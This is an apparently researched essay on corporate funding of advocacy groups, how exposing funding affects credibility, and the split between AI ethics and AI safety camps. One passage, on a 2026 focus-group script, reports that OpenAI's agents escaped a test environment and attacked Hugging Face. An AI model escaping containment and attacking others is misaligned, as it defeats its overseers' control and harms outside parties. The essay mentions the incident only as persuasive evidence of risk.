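An alliance is most misleading when one partner is funding the other and a legislator thinks they are independent. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues looked for signs of this in American federal rulemaking between 2003 and 2016. Agencies must consider public comments before they issue a final rule, and officials may reasonably treat a non-profit's comment as a check on a company's.

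The researchers started with 1,397 large American companies and used tax filings to trace grants from the companies' charitable foundations. They matched the grants to comments on federal rules. The companies submitted 16,008 comments, and 11,002 non-profits that received corporate grants submitted 52,488.

They found that a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after the company gave it money. The average chance that a particular company and a particular non-profit commented on the same rule in a given year was 0.175%. A grant in that year or the year before was associated with an increase equal to 76% of that average.

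Second, a given company and non-profit wrote more similar comments on the same rule when the company had recently given the non-profit a grant. The researchers measured similarity with software that compares the words in two documents, giving more weight to unusual ones. The difference was small, about 6% of a standard deviation, and statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

Third, agencies seemed to pay more attention to the company. When an agency issues a final rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments it received. This discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by about 16% of a standard deviation, when a non-profit that the company had recently funded also commented. Agencies that usually name commenters also named the company about 33% more often in these cases. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results.

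Companies may give money to non-profits that already agree with them, which could explain why both comment on the same rules. Bayer, a drug company, may fund health charities, and both will comment on health rules with or without a grant. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compare each pair of company and non-profit with itself over time. If Bayer and a charity comment on the same rules every year, the calculation excludes that steady habit and uses only changes around the time of a grant. In their strictest comparison, earlier grants were associated with commenting on the same rule, while grants made after the comments had no association. A shared interest that never changed would not produce that pattern.

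A company and a charity may share an interest only at times. The company might notice that they agree about a forthcoming rule and fund the charity then, so that it can afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation" and contrast it with "comments-for-sale", in which the non-profit changes its position to get the money. They doubt that companies could time their grants so precisely, but they can't rule it out. They also argue that even facilitation can mislead an agency that doesn't know about the grant, because the agency hears from the non-profits that a company chose to support and not from others that couldn't afford to comment.

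The researchers couldn't show that the grants changed any rule. They measured the agency's discussion of the comments because the legal text is too different in style to compare. But Love found that agencies often cite well-resourced groups and then reject their requests. The researchers' test of tone also offers limited reassurance. They found no sign that funded non-profits were using a company's vocabulary to argue against it, but they also found no sign that a grant brought the two closer in tone.

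Their case studies are better evidence that some companies buy support. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch sent the state regulator comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. Its director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the utilities if it wanted the money. These cases became known through journalists, court filings and leaks, so they don't show how common the practice is.

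The study covers only corporate foundations, not direct gifts by companies or large gifts by their executives, which the researchers couldn't trace. Its method would therefore miss the grants that the Anthropic investors Tallinn and Moskovitz make to AI safety groups, so its results aren't evidence about those grants. Two secondary results are still relevant to AI. The association between grants and commenting was stronger in industries where a few companies dominate. It appeared to be weaker for non-profits that do research or policy work, although the researchers describe that evidence as marginal at best.

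Researchers could adapt the method to AI safety groups by checking whether a group's demands moved closer to Anthropic's after it received a grant from an Anthropic investor. The answer would be less precise because there are so few groups.

### What should make an alliance hold

This research suggests five conditions under which an alliance between an AI company and a public-interest group should last. No study tested all five together, and some of the reasoning goes beyond what the researchers measured.

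A narrow shared demand should help, because it gives the partners less to disagree about. Opponents of abortion and advocates for the poor could fight the family cap together, but they could hardly have written a welfare bill together. Under the advocacy coalition framework, such an alliance probably won't outlive its purpose. A coalition formed around one clause should therefore last until the vote and then break up, while one that keeps adding demands should lose members before the vote. This prediction would be wrong if broad coalitions kept their members as well as narrow ones did during a bill's passage.

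Junk's results for crowded issues suggest that a common opponent gives partners a reason to put off their quarrels. In AI policy, partners might unite against a federal preemption proposal that would displace state laws several of them had worked for. Their alliance should be strongest while the proposal could still pass and weaken once it fails. If members leave when the threat is greatest, they care more about something else.

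Independent funding should make a group's alliance with a company more believable, but not necessarily longer-lasting. A group that depends on the company's money may be the most loyal partner, because it would lose its budget if it left. Peabody Coal, a regular donor to the St Louis branch of the NAACP, cut the branch off after it criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, the company explained that "We only give money to our friends." Independent funding should also make a group more willing to object when the company tries to weaken a bill.

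Partnerships should also last longer if the partners agree early on what they won't trade away. Bills change as they move through a legislature, and a company may accept an amendment that removes the part its ally cared about most. If both have said in advance that they won't support a bill without independent audits, for example, an amendment is less likely to surprise either of them. This is the most speculative of the five conditions, since none of these studies measured such agreements. It could also fail in practice, because a public promise to walk away makes a late compromise harder. Researchers could use dated letters and successive drafts of bills to check whether coalitions with stated limits survived amendments better than those without.

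Finally, the alliance must do little harm to each partner's reputation. GLAAD, a gay and lesbian rights organisation, endorsed AT&T's merger with T-Mobile, and its president and six board members resigned after the press revealed that AT&T had funded it. An AI safety group whose supporters distrust Anthropic could face a similar backlash for signing a joint letter with the company, even if it had never taken money from Anthropic or its investors. Accusations that safety groups serve AI developers should affect alliances mainly by increasing this risk. If so, accused groups should sign fewer joint letters with companies but still endorse many of the same bills on their own. If they also stop endorsing the bills, they have more likely changed their minds about the policy.

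## Does exposing industry ties weaken an advocate?

An accusation of serving AI developers harms an advocate only if it changes what other people do. Voters might stop believing a safety group's warnings, legislators might ignore its advice, and other groups might stop signing letters with it. Researchers have run many experiments on how voters react to a group's identity or backers, and at least one on how politicians react, but none appears to have tested coalition partners.

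### Voters and hidden donors

Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky reported an early experiment about anonymous donors in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013). Their 1,213 participants watched a real advertisement from Missouri's 2010 Senate race in which the political committee American Crossroads attacked the Democratic candidate, Robin Carnahan. Some then saw a list of the committee's five largest donors and the amounts they gave, while others read news articles about the committee.

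Participants who saw the donor list supported Carnahan more, so the attack worked less well on them. A news article naming the top donors appeared to have no effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). An article saying that the committee kept its donors secret weakened the attack more than the list did.

People mostly learn about Jaan Tallinn's grants to safety groups from opinion columns and social media posts, which resemble the news article more than the list. If the result applies to these groups, naming a group's donors in a column may do it little harm, but a group caught hiding a grant could suffer more than one that publishes it.

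Disclosing a group's donors may do no more than remove the benefit of seeming independent. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed people a fictional attack ad and varied who had paid for it. The ad worked better when it came from an unknown group than when it came from the rival candidate. Once people learned who the group's donors were, the ad worked equally well from either sponsor. Ads from groups with small donors did no better than ads from groups with large ones. So a safety group that replaced Tallinn's money with thousands of small donations might become more independent without gaining much credit from the public.

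*Attacks without consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) suggests why unknown groups have this advantage. In three experiments, candidates benefited when a party, or especially a group, ran an attack ad in their place, most likely because many voters didn't connect the candidate with the ad. Critics who link safety groups to Anthropic supply that kind of connection. But a candidate obviously gains when someone attacks his opponent, whereas people disagree about whether Anthropic gains from a safety group's warnings.

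Other experiments found weaker effects. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, showed 2,020 online participants an ad attacking an invented state senator. His favourability fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whatever the disclaimer said. A disclaimer naming four top donors, the largest of whom had given $3 million, reduced the damage slightly, but the difference from an ad with no disclaimer wasn't statistically significant. A disclaimer saying that the group did not disclose its donors was generally ineffective, although news of secrecy had hurt American Crossroads in 2013. Dowling and colleagues think the disclaimer's wording may have been too subtle for the average voter.

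Competing information can also weaken the effect. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, showed 327 university students real advertisements about three Californian ballot measures, after some of them had read an editorial arguing the other side. The editorials changed opinion every time, while naming a credible donor in the ad had small and inconsistent effects. The study did not test whether naming a disreputable donor hurts a campaign. In another American experiment, information about candidates' donors changed people's choices when they knew nothing else, but most of the effect disappeared once they knew each candidate's party, ideology and experience.

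### Does it matter who makes the argument?

Advocates usually give reasons for their position, and a good reason may persuade people no matter who offers it. Dür tested this in *How interest groups influence public opinion*, using the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the European Union and the United States were negotiating. He asked 6,826 people in France, Germany and Britain what they thought of the agreement. A control group just answered the question, while twelve other groups first read different combinations of source and argument. For example, some people in Britain read that the Confederation of British Industry expected 150,000 new jobs, and others read Greenpeace's warning that foreign companies could sue Britain in private tribunals.

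The arguments changed people's views regardless of who made them. The complaint that the negotiations took place behind closed doors lowered support slightly, and by the same amount whether it came from Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or unnamed "opponents". Accounting for how much people trusted each source didn't change the result. People had noticed the source, because their answers to a later question showed that the experiment had changed their beliefs about where each organisation stood.

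Dür ran a second experiment in Germany and Spain, on the Paris climate agreement. This time people read only that a source supported or opposed the agreement, with no argument. The source again made little difference, except that people told that groups such as Friends of the Earth opposed the agreement supported it significantly less than people told that businesses opposed it. One would expect an environmental group to support a climate agreement, so its opposition was surprising.

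The capture accusation may work by making an advocate's position less surprising. When Anthropic asks the government to regulate AI developers, it seems to be arguing against its own interest, which should make people take the request more seriously. If they come to believe that the rules would hurt its rivals more than Anthropic, the request looks like ordinary lobbying. A safety group has less of this credibility to lose, since people already expect it to ask for safety laws.

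### Politicians distrust lobbyists but may still listen

Politicians deal with lobbyists far more often than voters do, so they might discount an interested source more heavily. Cruz tested this in *Unreliable yet influential?* with about 300 Chilean politicians, including mayors, local councillors and members of Congress. He first asked them how much a politician like them would trust various sources. On a seven-point scale, interest groups averaged 4.3, while an academic and a government agency averaged 5.5. An association of private banks scored lowest, at 3.6.

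The politicians then read about three invented policies, each with benefits and costs. Cruz randomly varied who described the costs and asked the politicians to rate each policy out of ten. If distrust mattered, they should have rated a policy lower when a trusted source described its costs.

| Policy | Critic and average rating | Critic and average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Housing density | Academic: 5.5 | Invented housing association: 5.4 |
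| Nuclear energy | Government agency: 3.8 | Oceana, an environmental group: 4.3 |
| Bank regulation | Bank workers' union: 5.8 | Association of private banks: 6.2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all three policies, a politician's trust in the critic didn't predict the rating either.

Cruz's results are weaker support for lobbyists' influence than they first appear. Every politician read criticism of each policy, so the experiment compares the sources with each other but can't show that any of them persuaded anyone. On bank regulation, he compared two interest groups, which doesn't show whether a neutral source would have done better. On nuclear energy, politicians seemed to rate the policy half a point lower out of ten when the critic was the more trusted one, and a larger sample might have confirmed this. Cruz notes that the descriptions may have been too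 brief and that politicians' ratings in a survey aren't votes.

### Why distrust may not matter

If a claim is easy to check, the audience doesn't have to trust whoever makes it. Suppose a safety group tells a legislator that a bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The legislator's staff can read the bill, so it hardly matters who funds the group. But if the group says it has seen confidential evidence that a model is dangerous, the staff have to rely on the group's honesty.

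Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins make a similar point in a theory that Lesenyie describes. People accept advice from a speaker who seems knowledgeable and shares their interests. But the threat of being checked, or a penalty for lying, can make a speaker believable even when the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. A lobbyist who expects to need the same legislator's help next year has a reason not to mislead her now.

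By this reasoning, exposing industry ties should hurt evaluators such as METR more than campaigners such as Encode. METR reports on unreleased models and internal records that few outsiders can examine, while anyone can check most of a campaigner's arguments about a bill by reading it. The accusation also hurts forecasts more than descriptions. Nobody can check today whether an AI system will escape human control in five years, so people judge the forecast by what they think of the forecaster.

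The source mattered more in a 2016 American experiment on non-profits that write legislation, as AI safety groups sometimes help to do. The 591 participants read an invented news story about a state senator's bill to tie colleges' funding to their performance. Some versions said the Gates Foundation had written the bill, some credited a policy organisation called Complete College America, and others named no author. Naming the foundation raised participants' ratings of the policy's likely effectiveness by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale.

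That advantage disappeared when the story also quoted a university president who objected to the bill. Readers then became more likely to think that special interests had bought the senator if the Gates Foundation was the author, but there was no clear increase for Complete College America. The president had criticised only the policy, so an ordinary disagreement was enough to make a famous donor look suspicious. Each version had only about 100 readers, so the exact figures are uncertain. But contested AI bills also draw objections, and a safety group backed by a well-known billionaire might face this suspicion before anyone made the accusation.

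### Evidence from AI

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have told randomly chosen people that an AI safety group has ties to developers and measured the effect. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes somewhat close. The June 2026 poll asked 1,690 American adults about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. While 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Yet 89% wanted companies to be required to publish their safety test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews before release.

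Many people must therefore distrust the companies' proposals but support mandatory publication. Only 11% opposed publication, so even if all of them distrusted the proposals, about three-quarters of those who distrusted the proposals still supported publication. But Verasight didn't ask people to judge these measures as Anthropic's idea, and some might have changed their minds if it had. The question about trust also concerned companies, so it doesn't show how people regard independent advocates.

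Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more directly about who gives the warning. In July and August 2026 the firm played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions with a dial. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

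The second script dropped the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that this had a sizeable persuasive effect and made risks that had sounded like conjecture seem real. The conservatives may have distrusted the executives' motives, or they may just have wanted an example. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script and didn't assign people to the two versions at random, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Either way, a safety group worried about its reputation can cite documented incidents instead of asking people to trust an AI company's chief executive.

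### What an endorsement is worth

Most of these experiments gave people an argument to assess. Legislators often have less to go on, because a busy staff member may see only a list of organisations for and against a bill. Trust in those organisations then matters much more, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an AI company publicly supports a bill that is equally likely to be good or bad for the public, and a safety group can endorse or oppose it. An honest group studies the bill and usually judges correctly, endorsing 80% of good bills and 20% of bad ones. A captured group endorses every bill the company favours.

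Suppose an honest group endorses 80 of every 100 good bills and 20 of every 100 bad ones, while a captured group endorses every bill. If good and bad bills are equally common, a legislator who is sure that the group is honest can conclude from its endorsement that a bill has an 80% chance of being good. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the group is captured, she would expect it to endorse 85 of every 100 good bills and 40 of every 100 bad ones. So 85 of every 125 endorsed bills would be good, or 68%.

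| Chance that the group is captured | Chance that an endorsed bill is good | Chance that an opposed bill is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |

A captured group never opposes a bill that the company supports, so if a group does oppose one, the legislator knows it is honest, and there is still an 80% chance that the bill is bad. The accusation therefore makes a group less useful to its allies only when it agrees with the company. If the company opposes a bill and a captured group would always oppose it too, only the group's opposition loses value, not its endorsement.

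Agreement also makes the suspicion worse. If an honest group endorses half of the bills that Anthropic favours and a captured group endorses all of them, a legislator who thought there was a 25% chance that a group was captured should raise that to 40% after one endorsement and to about 57% after a second on a separate bill. An honest group that happened to agree with Anthropic twice would then look more likely to be captured than not, even without new evidence about its money. This is too harsh if the legislator has other reasons to trust the group, or if she knows that Anthropic mostly supports good bills.

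### When the dissent is fake

The calculation no longer holds if a captured group sometimes pretends to disagree. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the group is captured, and that a captured group opposes a quarter of the company's bills, regardless of their merits, to look independent. If the group opposes a bill, the chance that the bill is bad is now 70% instead of 80%. If the group endorses a bill, the chance that the bill is good rises slightly, from 60% to 62%, because captured groups account for a smaller share of endorsements.

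A more cunning company could publicly support a good bill that it secretly wants to kill, and have a captured group oppose the bill as too weak. If a captured group opposed all the good bills and endorsed all the bad ones, and the chance of capture was still 50%, a bill that the group opposed would have only a 40% chance of being bad. The group's opposition would then be mild evidence *for* the bill.

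Honest groups face a milder version of the same temptation. A group tired of being called Anthropic's puppet could prove its independence by opposing a bill it privately thinks is good. Legislators would then also learn less from its opposition, and the public might lose a useful law.

Real dissent usually hurts the company, so legislators can look at how much harm it does. Opposition that defeats an amendment the company badly wanted is harder to explain as a performance than opposition to a bill that is certain to pass. Public breaks with Anthropic like those of late 2026 are better evidence of independence if they damage the company's reputation or its chances in Congress. Detailed reasons also help, because legislators can then check the criticism itself.

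### The limits of exposure

Campaigners have long tried to discredit climate front groups by revealing who pays for them. Dieter Zinnbauer (2024), an adviser to The Good Lobby, a non-profit concerned with lobbying, thinks such revelations are no longer very newsworthy and provoke brief outrage at best and indifference at worst. Exposure can do little to citizen groups that proudly acknowledge their corporate backers, and Zinnbauer cites Tim Wood's 2023 paper on corporate front groups in climate politics to show that such groups exist.

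Accusers of AI safety groups have a similar problem, because much of their evidence comes from grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes itself. They can still publicize the grants to people who would never have visited the fund's website. But they can't easily claim to have uncovered a secret, and secrecy did the most damage in the experiment with American Crossroads.

Zinnbauer thinks that exposing hidden funding "always destroys trust", a stronger claim than the experiments support. As a remedy, he wants organisations to publish how much each funder gave, what share of the budget it was and what it paid for, and to repeat this wherever the work is used, including in testimony and jointly written papers. He also wants both funders and recipients to disclose, so that outsiders can compare their accounts.

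These details would improve the argument about METR, because a bare list of supporters makes Tallinn's fund look as important as donors who gave far more. The same details could make a dependent group look worse. Zinnbauer warns that some groups that industry effectively controls display a small foundation grant to seem independent.

### Would a coalition partner react differently?

A digital rights group deciding whether to sign a letter with an AI safety group has to consider how its own members and donors will react, as well as whether the letter's argument is sound. It might believe the safety group is honest and still refuse to sign, because it expects other people to believe the accusation that safety advocates serve AI developers.

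For this reason, Dür's and Cruz's results shouldn't reassure a coalition organiser very much. An accusation that changes no voter's mind could still break up an alliance if the leaders of the other groups overestimate how much voters care. "Hall of Mirrors", the study of corporate grants and federal rules, doesn't help here either, since it measured how non-profits and agencies behaved when officials mostly didn't know about the grants.

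Researchers could run an experiment on the staff who decide which letters coalition partners sign. Each would read an invitation to sign a letter on an AI bill, and the researchers would randomly vary whether the description of the lead group mentioned a grant from an Anthropic investor. Some versions would add that newspapers had already reported the grant. If the grant alone made staff less willing to sign, it would probably be because they distrusted the group or objected to the money. If they refused mainly when the press had reported it, they would be more afraid of the publicity. AI policy may have too few such staff for a precise answer, so the researchers would probably also have to include groups that work on privacy, labour and consumer protection.

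## Has the accusation kept AI ethics and AI safety groups apart?

AI ethics researchers accused safety advocates of helping the industry a few months before investors made similar accusations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

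Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied to the letter in a statement published by Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the technology could do. Such exaggeration flatters the companies and hides who is responsible, because people who think a chatbot has a mind may blame it instead of its makers. Gebru and her co-authors also complained that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

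They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders shouldn't write the rules, but they didn't trust academics to write them either, since most were "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, such as migrants under digital surveillance, content moderators with PTSD and artists whose work companies had taken.

Margaret Mitchell, another of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, said the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. But a pause was unlikely to benefit the industry as a whole, because it would have stopped OpenAI while it was ahead. It could have helped a competitor who needed time to catch up, and Musk announced his own AI company,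 xAI, that July. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, so a critic could have questioned her interests in the same way.

The charge fitted the next public statement better. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). It contained no demands on the companies. In June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such narratives "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their view.

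Critics feared that talk of extinction would give developers a say in the rules governments wrote. Officials can learn about a discriminatory hiring tool from rejected applicants and outside auditors, but they depend more on the companies for information about systems that don't exist yet.

### What safety advocates replied

In 2024 a writer who considers himself part of the safety community responded to the accusation in *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, published in Transformer. He argued that safety groups' spending on advocacy was tiny compared with the industry's, and that most of the industry was lobbying against rules of any kind. He cited a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying, that two-thirds of the meetings on AI held by members of the European Parliament in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

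He also pointed out that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had told people to worry about current problems instead of "speculative future risks". So the ethics researchers were also like Yandle's Baptists, sincere but useful to a large company. The writer goes too far when he suggests that Meta may have been stoking the quarrel to prevent regulation, since he offers no evidence.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the reasoning. Critics have to show that a supposed effect of extinction talk exists, that the talk caused it, and that this effect draws attention from present harms. Investment in AI did surge, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than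 warnings of extinction, and more investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to discrimination.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction talk could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms. They also accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms. So the two sides disagree more about how much distraction has happened than about whether it is possible.

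### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

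The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms. In every group of the largest experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

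In the second experiment, however, extinction headlines lowered the impact participants expected from immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small, statistically insignificant increase instead. Given its figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points would be surprising, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance, or the real effect was much smaller than 0.42 points.

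A commentator wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". That is too strong, because participants in Hoes's experiments could rate one danger highly without lowering their rating of another. A senator who holds a hearing on biological weapons can't use the same afternoon for a hearing on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

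The institutional record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Funding for ethics groups didn't stop at once. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than double its 2021 grant. Ethics groups might have received more without the open letters.

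Safety groups that want public support also have a practical reason to move closer to the ethics groups' subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, those about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern.

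### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

The two camps were already apart before 2023, so that year's accusation can't have created the gap, though it may have widened it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) described a "fuzzy split" between people who worked on near-term and long-term problems. The complaint about distraction is also older than the open letters. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, worried that stories about superintelligence drew attention from pressing issues.

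Stix and Maas proposed that the camps make an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for settling on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way, without sharing a theory of rights. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit cases where nobody will resolve the dispute soon but some action is urgent.

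Two people can have different reasons for supporting a law against AI that secretly manipulates people. One may want to curb companies that profit from surveillance, while the other may fear that a future government could use such tools to impose its values on every later generation. They can support the same clause without debating which danger is worse. Stix and Maas saw similar openings for cooperation on disinformation, military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together on military AI for years. Stix and Maas also thought both camps should want to know how AI regulators become vulnerable to capture.

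They warned that such agreements can collapse unexpectedly, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. An early deal on one policy may also cut short discussions that would have led both camps to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They recommended agreeing on concrete measures instead, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

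The proposal helps people who disagree about why AI is dangerous more than it helps people who distrust each other's motives. Suppose a digital rights group and a safety group both want independent audits. If the rights group believes that the safety group serves Anthropic, it will expect the safety group to give in when the company asks to choose its own auditors. The safety group's reasons for wanting audits then matter a great deal, because they help predict what it will concede.

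### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between the two research communities. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and each author by the keywords in all of that author's papers. They then mapped co-authorship among authors with more than one paper.

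Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a camp, and they call the divide "structural", but their method exaggerates it. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which pushes them towards the same label. If someone whose papers contained only safety keywords had written one of the 6,442 papers with someone whose papers contained only ethics keywords, the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed, so no such pair can exist in the data. They compared the result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers, so it doesn't correct for this problem.

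The study also measured how much the connection between the camps depends on a few bridging authors, who link them through chains of co-authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps, compared with 52.9% when the labels were random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, which would happen without any quarrel about ethics and safety.

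| Pair of authors | Share connected by a chain of five co-authorships or fewer |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| One safety author and one ethics author | 16.9% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the pairs that cross between camps would have been connected, so there is some separation. But by this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed.

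Even a perfect measure of co-authorship wouldn't show whether the two groups are split politically. A computer scientist and a sociologist may never write a paper together because they use different methods and need to publish at different conferences, but they can still sign the same letter to a legislator. The campaign staff who negotiate joint letters probably publish few papers at machine-learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller also combined six years of papers, so their measurements don't show whether collaboration fell after March 2023.

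### Rights and extinction in Brussels

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) examined how civil society organisations argued over the EU's AI Act and reconstructed the positions of two very active ones. She found a basic division between traditional digital rights groups, which put fundamental rights first, and newer AI-focused groups from the United States, which mainly wanted protection from existential and systemic risks. She thinks one view of risk is likely to win out over the other because civil society has little room to influence the EU.

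This shows different priorities, not opposed positions. One law can require both a check for discrimination in a welfare system and a safety test of a large model. The groups would be opponents only if one fought the other's demand or offered to give it up. Fenner chose the two organisations because they exemplify the division, so they can't show how many others fell in between. In another version of the study, she attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors. Those could include who funds a group, but this isn't a finding that industry captured anyone.

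The rights groups had already organised by November 2021, when 115 organisations issued joint demands on the AI Act. European Digital Rights, Access Now and others had drafted the demands (AlgorithmWatch, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*). In July 2023, 150 organisations called on EU institutions to limit discriminatory surveillance and resist lobbying by big technology companies (ECNL, *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights*, 2023).

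Shortly before the final negotiations that December, the Future of Life Institute signed a letter with groups from the AI ethics camp. Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights* demanded that organisations using high-risk AI assess its effect on fundamental rights, and that developers of general-purpose models face binding rules instead of voluntary codes. The other signatories included the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, AI Forensics, a federation of public service unions, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying and so has strong reason to be suspicious of any group that fronts for industry.

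The letter is close to what Stix and Maas proposed. It is also fairly good evidence that the accusation had not made others unwilling to work with the Future of Life Institute, since the signatories came together eight months after DAIR's attack. Accusers could point to the institute's contacts with developers. According to an undated description on a podcast page for Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, it "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions". But in this case the institute was asking for binding rules while developers lobbied for voluntary ones, which is better evidence of its loyalties than its contacts are.

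European Digital Rights, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL weren't among the twelve signatories. They may have refused, or nobody may have asked them. AlgorithmWatch comes closest to explaining a refusal in a position paper, where it says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when "superintelligence" gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing. This position rejects the safety groups' emphasis but doesn't rule out working with them.

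The rights groups' worries about undue influence have since focused on companies and officials. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) mentions a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman about a conflict of interest involving the AI Office, which helps enforce the Act. More than 133 organisations and experts opposed reopening the law, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. Comparing the signatories of these later letters with those of 2023 would show whether the mixed alliance lasted.

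### Other reasons for the distance

Some of the distance between the two groups comes from disagreement about what AI will do. One expert who answered the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not AI destroying humanity. Another thought the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible. These two experts would set different priorities even if no company stood to gain from either view.

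The disagreement isn't always between two distinct groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose their three top concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities, a typical safety concern, got 21.6%. Ethics and safety groups could both find their concerns near the top of the list.

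Political commitments divide the two groups more than the accusation does. DAIR called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, a "dangerous ideology". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article about AI and the global South, links the focus on existential risk to wealthy people in the North who overlook present suffering. Someone who believes this would avoid a longtermist group regardless of who funded it. Some of the reluctance comes from the other side. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint among engineers that ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system.

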